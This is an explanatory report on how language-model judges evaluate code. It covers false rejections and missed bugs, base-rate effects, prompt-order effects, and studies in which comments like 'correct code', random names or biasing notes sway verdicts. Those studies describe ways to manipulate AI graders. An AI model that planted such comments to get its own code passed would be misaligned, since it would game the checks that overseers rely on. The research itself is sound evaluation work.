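# Why language-model judges reject correct code and miss subtle bugs

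## What does a model do when it judges code, and how can it be wrong?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write a good deal of software, and people increasingly ask other language models to check it. A model that decides whether a program is correct, or which of two programs is better, is called a *judge*. The model that wrote the program is the *author model*. A *specification* states what the code must do, and may be a competition problem, a documentation comment or a sentence that a user typed. A program is correct if it meets its specification on every input that the specification allows.

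Benchmark builders, who compile standard sets of tasks for comparing models, turn judges' verdicts into scores. Developers use the verdicts to choose one program from several candidates or to hold back a change in review. Some researchers also train models on the verdicts. For example, *SWE-RM* (2025) describes using a judge's scores as the reward for software agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks over many steps.

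### What goes in and what comes out

A typical judge receives very little information. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) told each model that it was a senior software engineer specialising in code review, gave it a requirement and a Python function, and asked, "Does the code satisfy the requirement? Answer only with YES or NO." A longer version of the prompt also asked for a reason and a corrected program whenever the answer was NO. No version included tests, and the models judged the code without running it.

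The output need not be a bare yes or no. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *CodeJudge-Eval*, made judges choose among as many as nine labels, which separate wrong answers from crashes, timeouts and their combinations. Other judges give a mark, usually from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. It is also possible to get a finer score out of a yes/no judge, because a language model assigns a probability to each word it might produce next. *SWE-World* (2026) describes the common recipe, which compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

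score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. Whoever runs the judge picks the threshold for passing, so the same program, judged by the same model, passes at 0.5 and fails at 0.8.

Besides the specification and the code, some judges have a *reference solution* to compare the candidate with. They are either given one or write it themselves before giving a verdict. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three frontier models received the reference implementation and the results of the benchmark's own checks, which had already established whether the code worked. The models just had to label the kind of failure, yet all three gave the same set of labels in only 104 of 249 cases.

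### One program or two

Everything above concerns a judge that assesses one program at a time. In the other common format, the judge sees two programs for the same task and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, calls the first format "point-wise" and the second "pair-wise".

When a judge chooses between two programs, there is a right answer if only one is correct. If both are buggy, the judge can still choose one, so its choice does not show that the program is correct. The choice may also depend on which program comes first. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, found that judges built on large models often gave inconsistent results when the two candidates swapped places. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) therefore reports a separate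 accuracy figure for decisions that stay the same after the swap. Reward models avoid this order effect because they give each program its own numerical score.

### Why use a judge at all, and why a weak one?

Developers can check a program by running it against unit tests, small checks that feed the code an input and compare the output with the expected one. Somebody has to write those tests, and Wang and colleagues point out that somebody also has to configure an environment in which the code will run. For changes to large repositories, the set-up can differ from task to task. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports that judging code without running it takes less set-up but can be less reliable, and that surface features such as style sometimes sway the judgment.

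Often there are no tests to run. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) considers a user who has a specification and one generated program, but no test cases or worked examples. The user can ask a model to write tests, but the paper cites studies in which models made more mistakes writing tests when the code they were shown was already wrong.

Many evaluations both run code and use a judge. *AcademiClaw* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 80 tasks from university students' own work, ran programs where test cases existed and used a judge for open-ended material such as reports. Its choice of judge shows how a cheaper model ends up grading a better one. The team compared four candidates with human experts on 25 outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed best with the experts (a correlation of 0.93), but the team chose GPT-5.2 (0.91) because it cost much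 less per call. GPT-5.2 then graded newer models, including its own successor, GPT-5.4.

The cost of using a model as a judge is not trivial. *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,526 web-programming tasks, measured the cost per task of three judges from one model family and how well each agreed with people on a sample of 200.

| Judge | Cost per judged task | Correlation with human scores |
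|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $4.66 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $2.34 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.02 | 0.76 to 0.81 |

At these prices, judging one author model on the whole benchmark costs about $7,100 with the most expensive judge and about $1,600 with the cheapest. Lei and colleagues paid for the most expensive. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Variation in Verification* that strong, closed-source models are often used as judges. Companies that run models on their own machines have a stronger incentive to use small judges. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) put the hardware cost at about $300 for a model with 4 billion parameters and about $50,000 for one with 70 billion.

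A *weaker judge* is one that solves fewer programming problems than the author model does. The term is relative, so the same model can be a weak judge of one author's code and a strong judge of another's. A weaker judge can still be right, since checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, one can check a claimed factorisation of a large number just by multiplying the factors. A model that can write a solution may still misjudge one. Zhao and colleagues show a model that wrote a correct program for a problem and then accepted somebody else's wrong one. The task was to find the positive integer up to x whose digits have the largest sum, taking the biggest in case of a tie. The wrong program gives the right answer on both examples in the problem statement, but for x = 499 it returns 399, whose digits add up to 21, while those of 499 add up to 22.

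### The two errors and their names

In that last case, the judge called buggy code correct, which is a *false acceptance*, or missed bug. Calling correct code wrong is a *false rejection*. The program in the example contains a *subtle bug*, a defect that appears only on some inputs, in code that looks plausible.

Two rates describe a judge that looks at one program at a time. The *recognition rate* is the share of correct programs that it accepts, and the *detection rate* is the share of buggy programs that it rejects. A judge with a recognition rate of 70% falsely rejects 30% of correct programs. Both rates are needed to evaluate a judge, because one that accepts every program has a recognition rate of 100% and a detection rate of 0%.

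To measure either rate, researchers need programs they already know to be correct or buggy. They usually label programs by running tests, so a flawed test produces a wrong label. Many also plant the bugs themselves. A *mutant* is a correct program with one small change that makes it wrong. Jin and Chen paired a correct implementation with a buggy one for each of more than 700 tasks, so that they could measure both errors on the same tasks. Many of the buggy implementations had injected faults.

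Published work uses "false positive" for two opposite mistakes. In work on judging correctness, "correct" is normally the positive class, so a false positive is a buggy program that the judge accepted. In work on finding bugs, the positive event is an alarm, so a false positive is an alarm about a defect that does not exist. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), an industrial study of tools that scan code without running it, uses the phrase in this second sense.

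| What happened | Papers on judging correctness | Papers on finding bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts correct code | true positive | true negative |
| Judge rejects correct code (false rejection) | false negative | false positive |
| Judge accepts buggy code (false acceptance) | false positive | false negative |
| Judge rejects buggy code | true negative | true positive |

### One program, both errors

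A famous short algorithm can provoke either mistake. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore devised it in 1980 to find the majority element of a list, meaning the one that makes up more than half of it. In Python it looks like this:

```python
def majority(xs):
    candidate, count = None, 0
    for x in xs:
        if count == 0:
            candidate = x
        count += 1 if x == candidate else -1
    return candidate
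```

The program keeps one candidate and one counter. It raises the counter when an element equals the candidate and lowers it otherwise. When the counter is zero, the next element becomes the candidate.

Suppose the specification reads, "Return the element that makes up more than half of the list. Such an element always exists." On [2,2,1,1,2] the counter goes 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and the function correctly returns 2. But the function never counts how often each element occurs, and its counter is back at zero after the fourth element. A judge that looks for a tally of occurrences could well reject the code at that point. That would be a false rejection of *unconventional code*, meaning correct code whose form or algorithm differs from the usual solution.

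The program works because each time it lowers the counter, it pairs off two unequal elements. At the end, the list consists of these pairs plus any leftover copies of the candidate. Any other value appears at most once in each pair, so it fills at most half of the list, and only the candidate can be a majority.

The same code becomes buggy if the specification changes to "Return the element that makes up more than half of the list, or None if there is none." On [1,2,3] the counter goes 1, 0, 1 and the function returns 3, where it should return None. A judge that recognises the algorithm, or traces it only on a list or two that have a majority, will probably accept it. The fix is a second pass that counts the candidate's occurrences and returns None unless they exceed half the list's length.

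Descriptions of the algorithm differ on whether a majority element is assumed to exist. Moore's page, *A Linear Time Majority Vote Algorithm*, describes it as finding the majority element "provided there is such an element". Filliâtre's version, in *Boyer and Moore's MJRTY algorithm (1980)*, finds the majority "if any", with at most 2n comparisons for n votes. A mutant of the program is also easy to make. If the counter starts at 1 instead of 0, the function wrongly returns 1 on [2,2,1,1,2] but still correctly returns 2 on [2,2,2].

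A judge can understand code correctly and still misjudge it if it misses a clause in the specification. The clause itself may also be ambiguous. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) attributes 27% of the judgment failures it examined to ambiguous requirements, and does not count these as real failures of the judge.

### Why the mix of programs matters

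How far a user can trust a verdict depends on the two rates and on the base rate, the share of programs that were correct to begin with. For example, a judge might review 1,000 programs, 800 of them correct, and reject 30% of the correct ones and accept 20% of the buggy ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| Buggy programs | 40 | 160 | 200 |
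| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

This judge's acceptances are more reliable than its rejections. Only 40 of the 600 accepted programs, about 7%, are buggy, but 240 of the 400 rejected programs, or 60%, are correct. A developer who tries to fix every rejected program will therefore spend most of the time on correct code. The judge is right about 720 programs in all, fewer than the 800 it would get right by always saying YES.

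Plain accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a judge. In the easiest setting of *CodeJudge-Eval*, where most of the programs had errors, Zhao and colleagues found that always giving the most common label achieved 81.2% accuracy, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, achieved 80.1%. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the recognition rate and the detection rate. Balanced accuracy is 75% for the judge in the table and 50% for one that always outputs YES.

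When most of the programs are buggy, the same judge's rejections are mostly right, but many of the programs it accepts are broken. Crupi and colleagues collected programs from five small author models, and about 70% of the programs failed their tests. Given 300 correct programs and 700 buggy ones, the judge above accepts 210 of the correct programs and 140 of the buggy ones, so 40% of the programs it accepts are broken. Only 90 of the 650 programs it rejects are correct. If the author model is very good and 950 of the 1,000 programs are correct, the judge rejects 325 programs, and 285 of those, or 88%, are correct.

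Bug-finding has an extreme version of the same problem. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), they closed the scheme for good after AI-generated reports pushed the share of reports they could confirm below 5%.

These calculations simplify by holding the judge's two rates fixed while the author model changes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the chance of a false acceptance as a property of each faulty program, and argues that it must be measured on the author model's own errors. A judge that catches nearly every planted bug may still miss the mistakes a particular author model tends to make.

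## How often do judges reject correct code, and what reasons do they give?

Jin and Chen took their pairs of correct and buggy programs from three public collections of Python problems. HumanEval has 164 hand-written tasks, MBPP supplied just over 500 short ones, and QuixBugs has 40 algorithms with a known defect in each. The correct programs were the collections' own solutions or, for QuixBugs, the repaired versions. The buggy HumanEval programs came from an existing set with injected faults. They built some of the buggy MBPP programs by joining a faulty opening to the rest of the correct solution.

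No model wrote these programs, so the experiment measures how well each model judges but does not test what happens when a weak model judges a strong model's code. The table gives the results for the shortest prompt, which asked only for YES or NO.

| Judge | HumanEval: correct code rejected | HumanEval: buggy code accepted | MBPP: correct code rejected | MBPP: buggy code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
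| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 2.4% | 35.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 8.5% | 34.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 2.4% | 58.5% | 6.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters) | 35.9% | 6.7% | 60.9% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 57.3% | 17.1% | 74.7% | 3.6% |

Every judge in the table rejected correct code several times as often as it accepted buggy code. On MBPP, GPT-4o rejected 184 correct programs and accepted 19 buggy ones.

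Llama 3.1, the smallest model, did much worse than the others. It missed only 3.6% of bugs on MBPP, but it also accepted only a quarter of the correct programs. Its balanced accuracy was 61% on MBPP and 63% on HumanEval, compared with 80% and 86% for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five, rejected far more of the correct MBPP programs than GPT-4o or Gemini did, so the ranking does not simply follow capability.

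The results on QuixBugs were different. With the short prompt, Mistral accepted 40% of the buggy programs and rejected 40% of the correct ones, and Gemini accepted 22.5% of the buggy ones. QuixBugs has only 40 tasks, so a single program changes these rates by 2.5 points, but the judges missed too many bugs for chance to explain.

### What happens when the judge must explain itself

Jin and Chen also gave the same programs to the same models with two longer prompts. One asked for a verdict and a brief explanation, and the other asked for a verdict and, if it was NO, a specific explanation and a corrected program. The longer prompts mainly made GPT-4o reject more code. Of the 164 correct HumanEval programs, it rejected 43 when it gave only a verdict, 96 when it also had to explain, and 120 when it had to explain and repair. On MBPP, its false rejections rose from 35.9% to 74.1% and then to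 87.9%. It missed no bugs in either collection when it had to explain, and none or almost none when it also had to repair.

Not all of the other models showed the same pattern as GPT-4o. Each pair of figures in the next table gives the share of correct HumanEval programs the model rejected, followed by the share of buggy ones it accepted.

| Judge | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and repair |
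|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0% | 73.2% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |

Claude's results changed in the same direction as GPT-4o's, but much less. Mistral became more lenient when it had to explain its judgment and stricter when it also had to repair the code. Llama became much stricter when it had to explain, and hardly changed further when it also had to repair.

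Some of the smaller changes may be noise. Jin and Chen report a second set of results for the longest prompt, which serves as the baseline for a filter that runs the judge's proposed repair. In that set, Claude rejected 46.0% of the correct HumanEval programs, ten percentage points more than in the table, and Gemini rejected 25.0%, nine points fewer. Gemini's rejection rates in the second set are no higher than its verdict-only rates on any of the three collections, so there is little evidence that the longer prompt affected it. GPT-4o's shift still appears in the second set, with rejection rates of 70.7% on HumanEval and 88.7% on MBPP.

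The same researchers had already found this effect in an earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), which tested three models on correct programs only. GPT-4o's recognition rate on HumanEval fell from 52.4% to 22.0% and then to 11.0% across the three prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 59.1% to 53.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 78.0% to 67.0%. GPT-4o's rate was higher in the later paper, where it recognised 73.8% of the correct HumanEval programs with the shortest prompt. The direction of GPT-4o's shift is therefore much better established than the exact rate at which it rejects correct code.

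### Better reasoning or a stricter threshold?

A judge may miss fewer bugs because it has become better at telling buggy code from correct code, or just because it has a stricter threshold for answering YES.

Suppose a judge gives four correct programs scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four buggy programs scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With a pass mark of 0.55, it rejects one correct program and accepts one buggy one. At 0.75, it accepts no buggy programs but rejects two correct ones. At 0.85, it rejects three correct ones without catching any more bugs. Raising the pass mark doesn't change the scores. Better reasoning would change them, so that fewer buggy programs outscored correct ones.

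GPT-4o seems to get stricter as the prompt asks for more. When it had to repair as well as explain, it rejected another 24 correct HumanEval programs and caught no more bugs, because it was already catching them all. Its balanced accuracy on HumanEval fell from 86% with the shortest prompt to 63% with the longest. On MBPP, the longest prompt added 267 false rejections and prevented at most 19 missed bugs, or at least 14 false rejections per bug. A user might accept that ratio where a missed bug would do serious harm. On QuixBugs, Llama made more errors of both kinds with the longest prompt than with the shortest. It rejected 77.5% of correct programs, up from 52.5%, and accepted 30% of buggy ones, up from 27.5%.

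Both longer prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation. Because a language model writes from left to right, the explanation did not yet exist when the model wrote YES or NO, so it could not have informed the verdict. The prompt itself could influence the verdict, and two of the three steps in the longest prompt described what to do after a NO. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a richer prompt may imply different standards for the code, so part of the shift may not reflect any change in reasoning.

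Jin and Chen (2025) also tried two prompts that asked for analysis before a verdict. One had the model list the specification's requirements and check the code against each. The other had it describe the required behaviour and the code's actual behaviour, then compare them. The models recognised correct code more often than with the shortest prompt in 14 of 18 comparisons, and GPT-4o recognised 85.4% of correct HumanEval programs with the second prompt. But the experiment included no buggy programs, so a prompt that only made the models answer YES more often would have scored just as well.

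Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, ran the missing comparison by separately varying whether the reason came before or after the verdict and whether the prompt told the model to trace the circuit step by step. Three models judged 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The two modules in each pair shared a specification, and a simulator had confirmed that one passed its tests and the other failed. The figures again show correct code rejected and buggy code accepted.

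| What the judge writes | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then short reason | 58.8% / 1.8% | 53.5% / 2.6% | 38.6% / 3.5% |
| Verdict, then step-by-step trace | 61.4% / 3.5% | 58.8% / 3.5% | 34.2% / 1.8% |
| Short reason, then verdict | 33.3% / 10.5% | 23.7% / 13.2% | 27.2% / 2.6% |
| Step-by-step trace, then verdict | 19.3% / 8.8% | 18.4% / 14.0% | 15.8% / 3.5% |

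Tracing the circuit before giving a verdict cut false rejections by more than half in all three models, while tracing it afterwards made little difference. Gemma missed no more bugs, so it had become better at telling correct modules from buggy ones. The two GPT-4.1 models did miss more bugs, which suggests that they also became more lenient, but their overall accuracy still rose by 16 and 12 points. Mahmud tested Llama 3.3 70B with only the first and last of these prompts. Its false rejections fell from 41.2% to 28.9%, but its missed bugs rose from 26.3% to 36.0% and its accuracy stayed at about two-thirds, so little changed except its threshold for rejecting code.

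Jin and Chen's 2026 result is therefore poor evidence that reasoning makes a judge worse. GPT-4o became stricter when the prompt also asked it for an explanation and a repair, but it could not write out its reasoning before it decided. Mahmud's models also gave short answers, except for those that already reasoned at length before answering, which gained little from the new order.

### Newer models and harder code

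Mahmud's study is the closest thing to a replication of Jin and Chen's with 2026 models, and many of its judges are newer than any of theirs. The imbalance persisted. Together, the twelve models rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, while false rejection rates ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1. Rates varied widely even among current models, as GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9% of correct modules and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected 13.2%.

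False rejections were also consistent across runs. Mahmud drew five answers per module from each of three models and took the majority vote. All five answers agreed in 93% to 94% of cases, and voting did not improve accuracy. Asking the same judge again is therefore unlikely to reverse a false rejection.

Judges can also accept wrong code. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 proposed code changes (patches) to Django, a large web framework. The models could read the whole repository and run commands. Depending on the model and its effort setting, they rejected 6% to 20% of the correct patches and accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong ones.

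The choice of wrong patches explains some of this reversal. All 55 had already passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. A stronger set of tests caught 52 of them, and the other three failed only on inputs that no test covered, so the sample contained few obvious bugs. The prompt also told the reviewers to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Some of the supposed misses may have been reasonable verdicts. According to a language model's check of the labels, the original request did not require the behaviour that the failing test checked for 32 of the 55 wrong patches. Whether judges more often reject correct code or miss bugs depends at least partly on the bugs and the instructions.

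Jin and Chen's figures have the same weakness because they also depend on labels. Jin and Chen treated each collection's solution as correct, although a short description can be read in more than one way. In Mahmud's study, the only module that all twelve judges got wrong had a specification that did not match its reference design. Shen and colleagues rechecked their 90 labels and changed 11. Some of Jin and Chen's false rejections are probably fair objections too. But bad labels cannot explain why GPT-4o rejected 43 programs with one prompt and 120 with another, since the programs and labels were the same.

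The tasks were short textbook functions, without the dependencies and hidden state of a real codebase. The missed-bug rates may also be too low, because planted bugs are easier to catch. On 42 circuit designs for which Mahmud had both real and planted bugs, judges missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones, while false rejections hardly changed.

HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021, so the models may have seen the solutions in training. Having seen a solution may not help a model judge code. When Shen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the description of a problem, it reproduced 67% of the official fixes' lines that were not in the description. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches on problems whose fix it recalled completely, and 27% on those it recalled in part. Harder problems may account for some of that gap, and the comparison covers only wrong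 patches. Still, these results give no reason to think that familiarity made Jin and Chen's judges look better than they were.

### The reasons for rejection

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that judges gave for rejecting correct code into twelve categories, according to the main complaint. Four of the categories made up 87.2% of the explanations.

| Complaint | Number | Share | What the judge claims |
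|---|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 2,018 | 48.2% | The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step |
| Added requirement | 589 | 14.1% | The code breaks a rule that the specification does not contain |
| Boundary error | 553 | 13.2% | The code is off by one, or uses < where it needs ≤ |
| Misread specification | 492 | 11.7% | The code fails a requirement that the judge has misunderstood |

Suppose a function must return the average of a list of numbers, and it divides the sum by the length. A judge that rejects it for not returning 0 on an empty list has added a requirement. A judge that says the sum leaves out the last number has claimed a boundary error that doesn't exist, and one that says the function should return the median has misread the specification. The category of added requirements can be blurred, because a human reviewer might well raise the empty list too, though probably as a question.

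Logic error was the most common complaint for all five models, and the least informative. Jin and Chen found that these complaints often came without any input on which the code would fail, so a developer had nothing to check. Llama produced 217 of the 589 added requirements, more than a third, and GPT-4o produced 169 of the 553 boundary complaints.

These complaints may not have caused the rejections, because the model gave its verdict first and may have written the explanation to justify it. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each explanation supported its verdict. They counted 61 outright contradictions in GPT-4o's answers, and in 93% of these it rejected the code but gave an explanation that supported it. Gemini mostly did the reverse, accepting code and then describing a fault in 88% of its 147 contradictions.

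Mahmud saw the same thing with circuits. In 15 answers, a model gave a verdict, worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion. Gemma, for example, called a module correct and then explained that it computed the wrong function. All 15 verdicts were correct when the reasoning came before the verdict.

Even a judge that has evidence can give reasons that do not hold up. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a study of weak reviewers auditing strong coding agents, the exception was Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model that over-rejected in 41 of 53 cases. The study reports that 173 of the 198 over-rejections its researchers audited contradicted the evidence they cited.

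Explanations can also be wrong when the verdict is right. Among buggy programs that judges had correctly rejected, Jin and Chen found that the explanations matched the symptom, such as wrong output, in more than 90% of cases, but matched the type of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and the collection. "Wrong output" fits most bugs, so the first figure is not very impressive. In Mahmud's audit, the strongest judges nearly always named the real defect, but Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy modules as buggy and correctly explained only 41%.

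The newer studies found similar complaints about correct code. Mahmud's judges misapplied the rules of Verilog, invented requirements about timing and reset behaviour, and objected to legal constructs from a newer dialect. Shen and colleagues, however, found only one complaint about a defect that did not occur in the 27 reviews where a Claude model rejected a correct Django patch. Eighteen complaints described real defects that the official fix shared, and five described real defects outside the request. Language models sorted these complaints, and no person checked the results. If their sorting is right, the judges mostly read the code accurately but held it to too strict a standard, and a clearer statement of what the patch must do might help.

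Only a small fraction of the 4,190 complaints in Jin and Chen's study concerned readability, speed or numerical precision. This is evidence, though not conclusive, against the view that judges reject code because of how it looks. Jin and Chen asked the models only whether the code met the requirement and told them to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints, which discouraged such complaints. A judge could also reject code because it looks unfamiliar, then cite a problem with its logic. Changing how a program is written without changing its behaviour would show whether appearance affects the verdict.

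## Do judges penalise code for being written in an unusual way?

Code can be unusual in three ways. *Surface form* covers names, comments and layout. *Structure* is how a program arranges its steps, for example with recursion where most people would write a loop. The *algorithm* is the method the program uses to solve the problem.

In the majority function from the first section, renaming `candidate` to `qzx` would change only the surface form, and replacing the loop with a recursive call would change the structure. Sorting the list and returning the middle element would be a different algorithm. It works whenever a majority exists, because a value that fills more than half of a sorted list must occupy the middle position.

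A judge that understands the original function needs no new reasoning to accept the renamed version, but it has to work out why sorting gives the right answer. It is therefore reacting to appearance if it rejects only the renamed version, while a judge that rejects the sorting version may just have failed to see why it is correct.

### Names, comments and unused code

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether surface form affects judges' verdicts by altering programs in ways that did not change their output. They collected C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go programs submitted to AtCoder, a programming contest site. For each language they chose 200 problems, took one correct and one wrong program for each problem, and removed every comment. Six judges reasoned briefly before giving a verdict on these programs and on six altered versions of them.

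The table shows the results for Python and four of the judges. As before, the first figure in each pair is the share of correct code rejected, and the second is the share of buggy code accepted.

| Alteration | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% / 36.9% | 20.3% / 36.5% | 35.8% / 19.3% | 51.0% / 16.5% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 7.8% / 49.0% | 11.9% / 48.2% | 17.2% / 34.7% | 16.7% / 41.9% |
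| Comment crediting an expert | 15.4% / 39.2% | 18.7% / 39.8% | 36.8% / 18.7% | 53.8% / 16.5% |
| Comment crediting a beginner | 20.4% / 29.0% | 24.0% / 32.2% | 46.8% / 13.2% | 50.5% / 15.1% |
| Comments that misdescribe the program | 39.5% / 17.5% | 31.2% / 23.5% | 51.3% / 14.5% | 75.5% / 7.0% |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 12.7% / 44.6% | 15.7% / 48.2% | 27.0% / 31.0% | 50.0% / 18.1% |
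| One unused function | 22.3% / 32.8% | 18.4% / 43.2% | 39.3% / 19.8% | 55.6% / 17.2% |

Random names mostly made the judges more lenient, even though they would make code harder for a person to read. Across six judges and five languages, the judges accepted more of the correct programs after the renaming in 22 of 30 comparisons, and more of the buggy ones in 27 of 30. Moon and colleagues also tried names of different lengths with Gemini. One-letter names made it stricter, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. The researchers suggest that the judge treats long names as a sign of sophistication, but they did not test this.

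Adding one unused function to a program had no consistent effect on the judges. GPT-4o rejected seven percentage points more of the correct Python programs, while Gemini rejected slightly fewer. Adding eight, which lengthened the average correct program from about 330 characters to about 1,940, had a clearer effect on Gemini. Its false rejections fell from 20% to 11%, but its missed bugs rose from 37% to 53%.

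Some comments had much larger effects. Adding the words "correct code" cut Llama 70B's false rejections by two-thirds but more than doubled the bugs it missed. Comments that misdescribed the program raised false rejections the most, by 22 to 27 points for GPT-4o in every language. One of the altered programs calculated how long a group of travellers would need to pass through six cities when each leg of the journey could carry a limited number of people per minute. The program correctly looked for the leg with the smallest capacity, and the judge accepted it. After a comment with a false description was added, the judge rejected the program and used the description in its reasoning. A human reviewer could fairly ask for such a comment to be fixed, but the judge was asked only whether the code was correct.

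Most of these alterations changed how strict the judges were much more than how well they told correct code from buggy code. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy is between 71% and 75% in every row of the table. Misleading comments were the clearest exception, lowering balanced accuracy from 66% to 59% for Llama 70B and from 72% to 67% for Claude.

To reduce these effects, Moon and colleagues had Gemini write test cases for the Python programs and then work through the code on them without running it. This reduced the effect of misleading comments on correct code from 11 points to 3. But the "correct code" comment still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8 points, and random names raised it by 6 points instead of 5. The method also made Gemini reject 36% of the unaltered correct programs, up from 20%, and lowered its overall accuracy from 72% to 67%.

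Larger models were not reliably more robust. On average, misleading comments shifted rates by 20.8 points for GPT-4o and 16.1 for GPT-4o mini, and by 19.1 for Llama 70B and 11.7 for Llama 8B. But Llama 8B accepted only 12% of the unaltered correct Python programs, so that rate had little room to fall. The "correct code" comment, which pushed rates in the opposite direction, shifted Llama 8B's by 28.7 points and Llama 70B's by 24.7. All six judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

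### Descriptions of the code and the order of the candidates

A verdict can also change when the code stays the same. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave judges pairs of candidate programs, one correct and one wrong, and varied only their order and the wording of the prompt. The prompt told the judge to write its own answer first and compare both candidates with it. Some versions also included a short note about each candidate, for example calling the first a refined revision and the second an unrefined draft. The notes were not based on the programs, so they should not have affected the verdict.

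The next table shows how often two small open models chose the correct program on code-generation tasks. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Note on the first program / on the second | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct one first | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct one second | Qwen3-4B, correct one first | Qwen3-4B, correct one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 61.0% | 44.3% | 67.5% | 75.4% |
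| In line with an expert handbook / non-canonical | 78.1% | 23.9% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Refined revision / unrefined draft | 86.9% | 16.8% | 76.7% | 65.5% |
| Confident tone / hesitant tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 76.4% | 66.9% |
| Extended and detailed / concise | 30.4% | 72.1% | 57.6% | 80.2% |

Even without notes, Qwen2.5-Coder did better when the correct program came first, and Qwen3 did better when it came second.

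The handbook-note experiment comes closest to testing whether judges penalise unusual code, but it tests only the effect of labelling code as unusual. When the correct program came second and the note called it non-canonical, Qwen2.5-Coder chose it 24% of the time, down from 44% without notes. Qwen3's rate fell by only four points. Because the other note praised the wrong program, the drops could reflect a penalty for code labelled unusual, a bonus for code labelled approved, or both.

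Judges were less favourable to a program when a note described it as long. Moon and colleagues found the reverse with Gemini, which became more lenient as the code itself grew, so longer code evidently has no consistent advantage.

The notes had more influence on hard problems. In the code-repair task, when the correct program came second, Qwen3 chose it 96.2% of the time on easy items, and 94.0% when the notes called the wrong program a refined revision. On hard items, the same notes lowered the figure from 54.5% to 36.7%. Judges seem to rely more on labels when they can't easily tell from the code which program is correct.

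Repeating the question would not expose this problem. Qwen2.5-Coder gave the same answer on two runs for 59% of the code-generation pairs without notes. With the notes about tone, it did so for 86%, largely because it kept choosing the first program.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a GPT model, which was more accurate and gave the same answer twice for 85% of the code-generation pairs. Its accuracy rose from 80% to 89% with the "refined" note and fell to 70% with the note about length. To save money, they tested it only with the correct candidate first, so the rise may just mean that the note happened to point to the right program. The Qwen3 percentages count only usable verdicts, which the model gave on just 44% of inputs across all tasks.

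### Programs that different people wrote

Two people who solve the same problem independently may write programs that differ in names, structure and algorithm all at once. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, gave models pairs of such programs in C++, Java or Python and asked whether the two always produce the same output. They labelled a pair equivalent if both programs had passed the contest's tests, and non-equivalent if one had passed and the other had failed.

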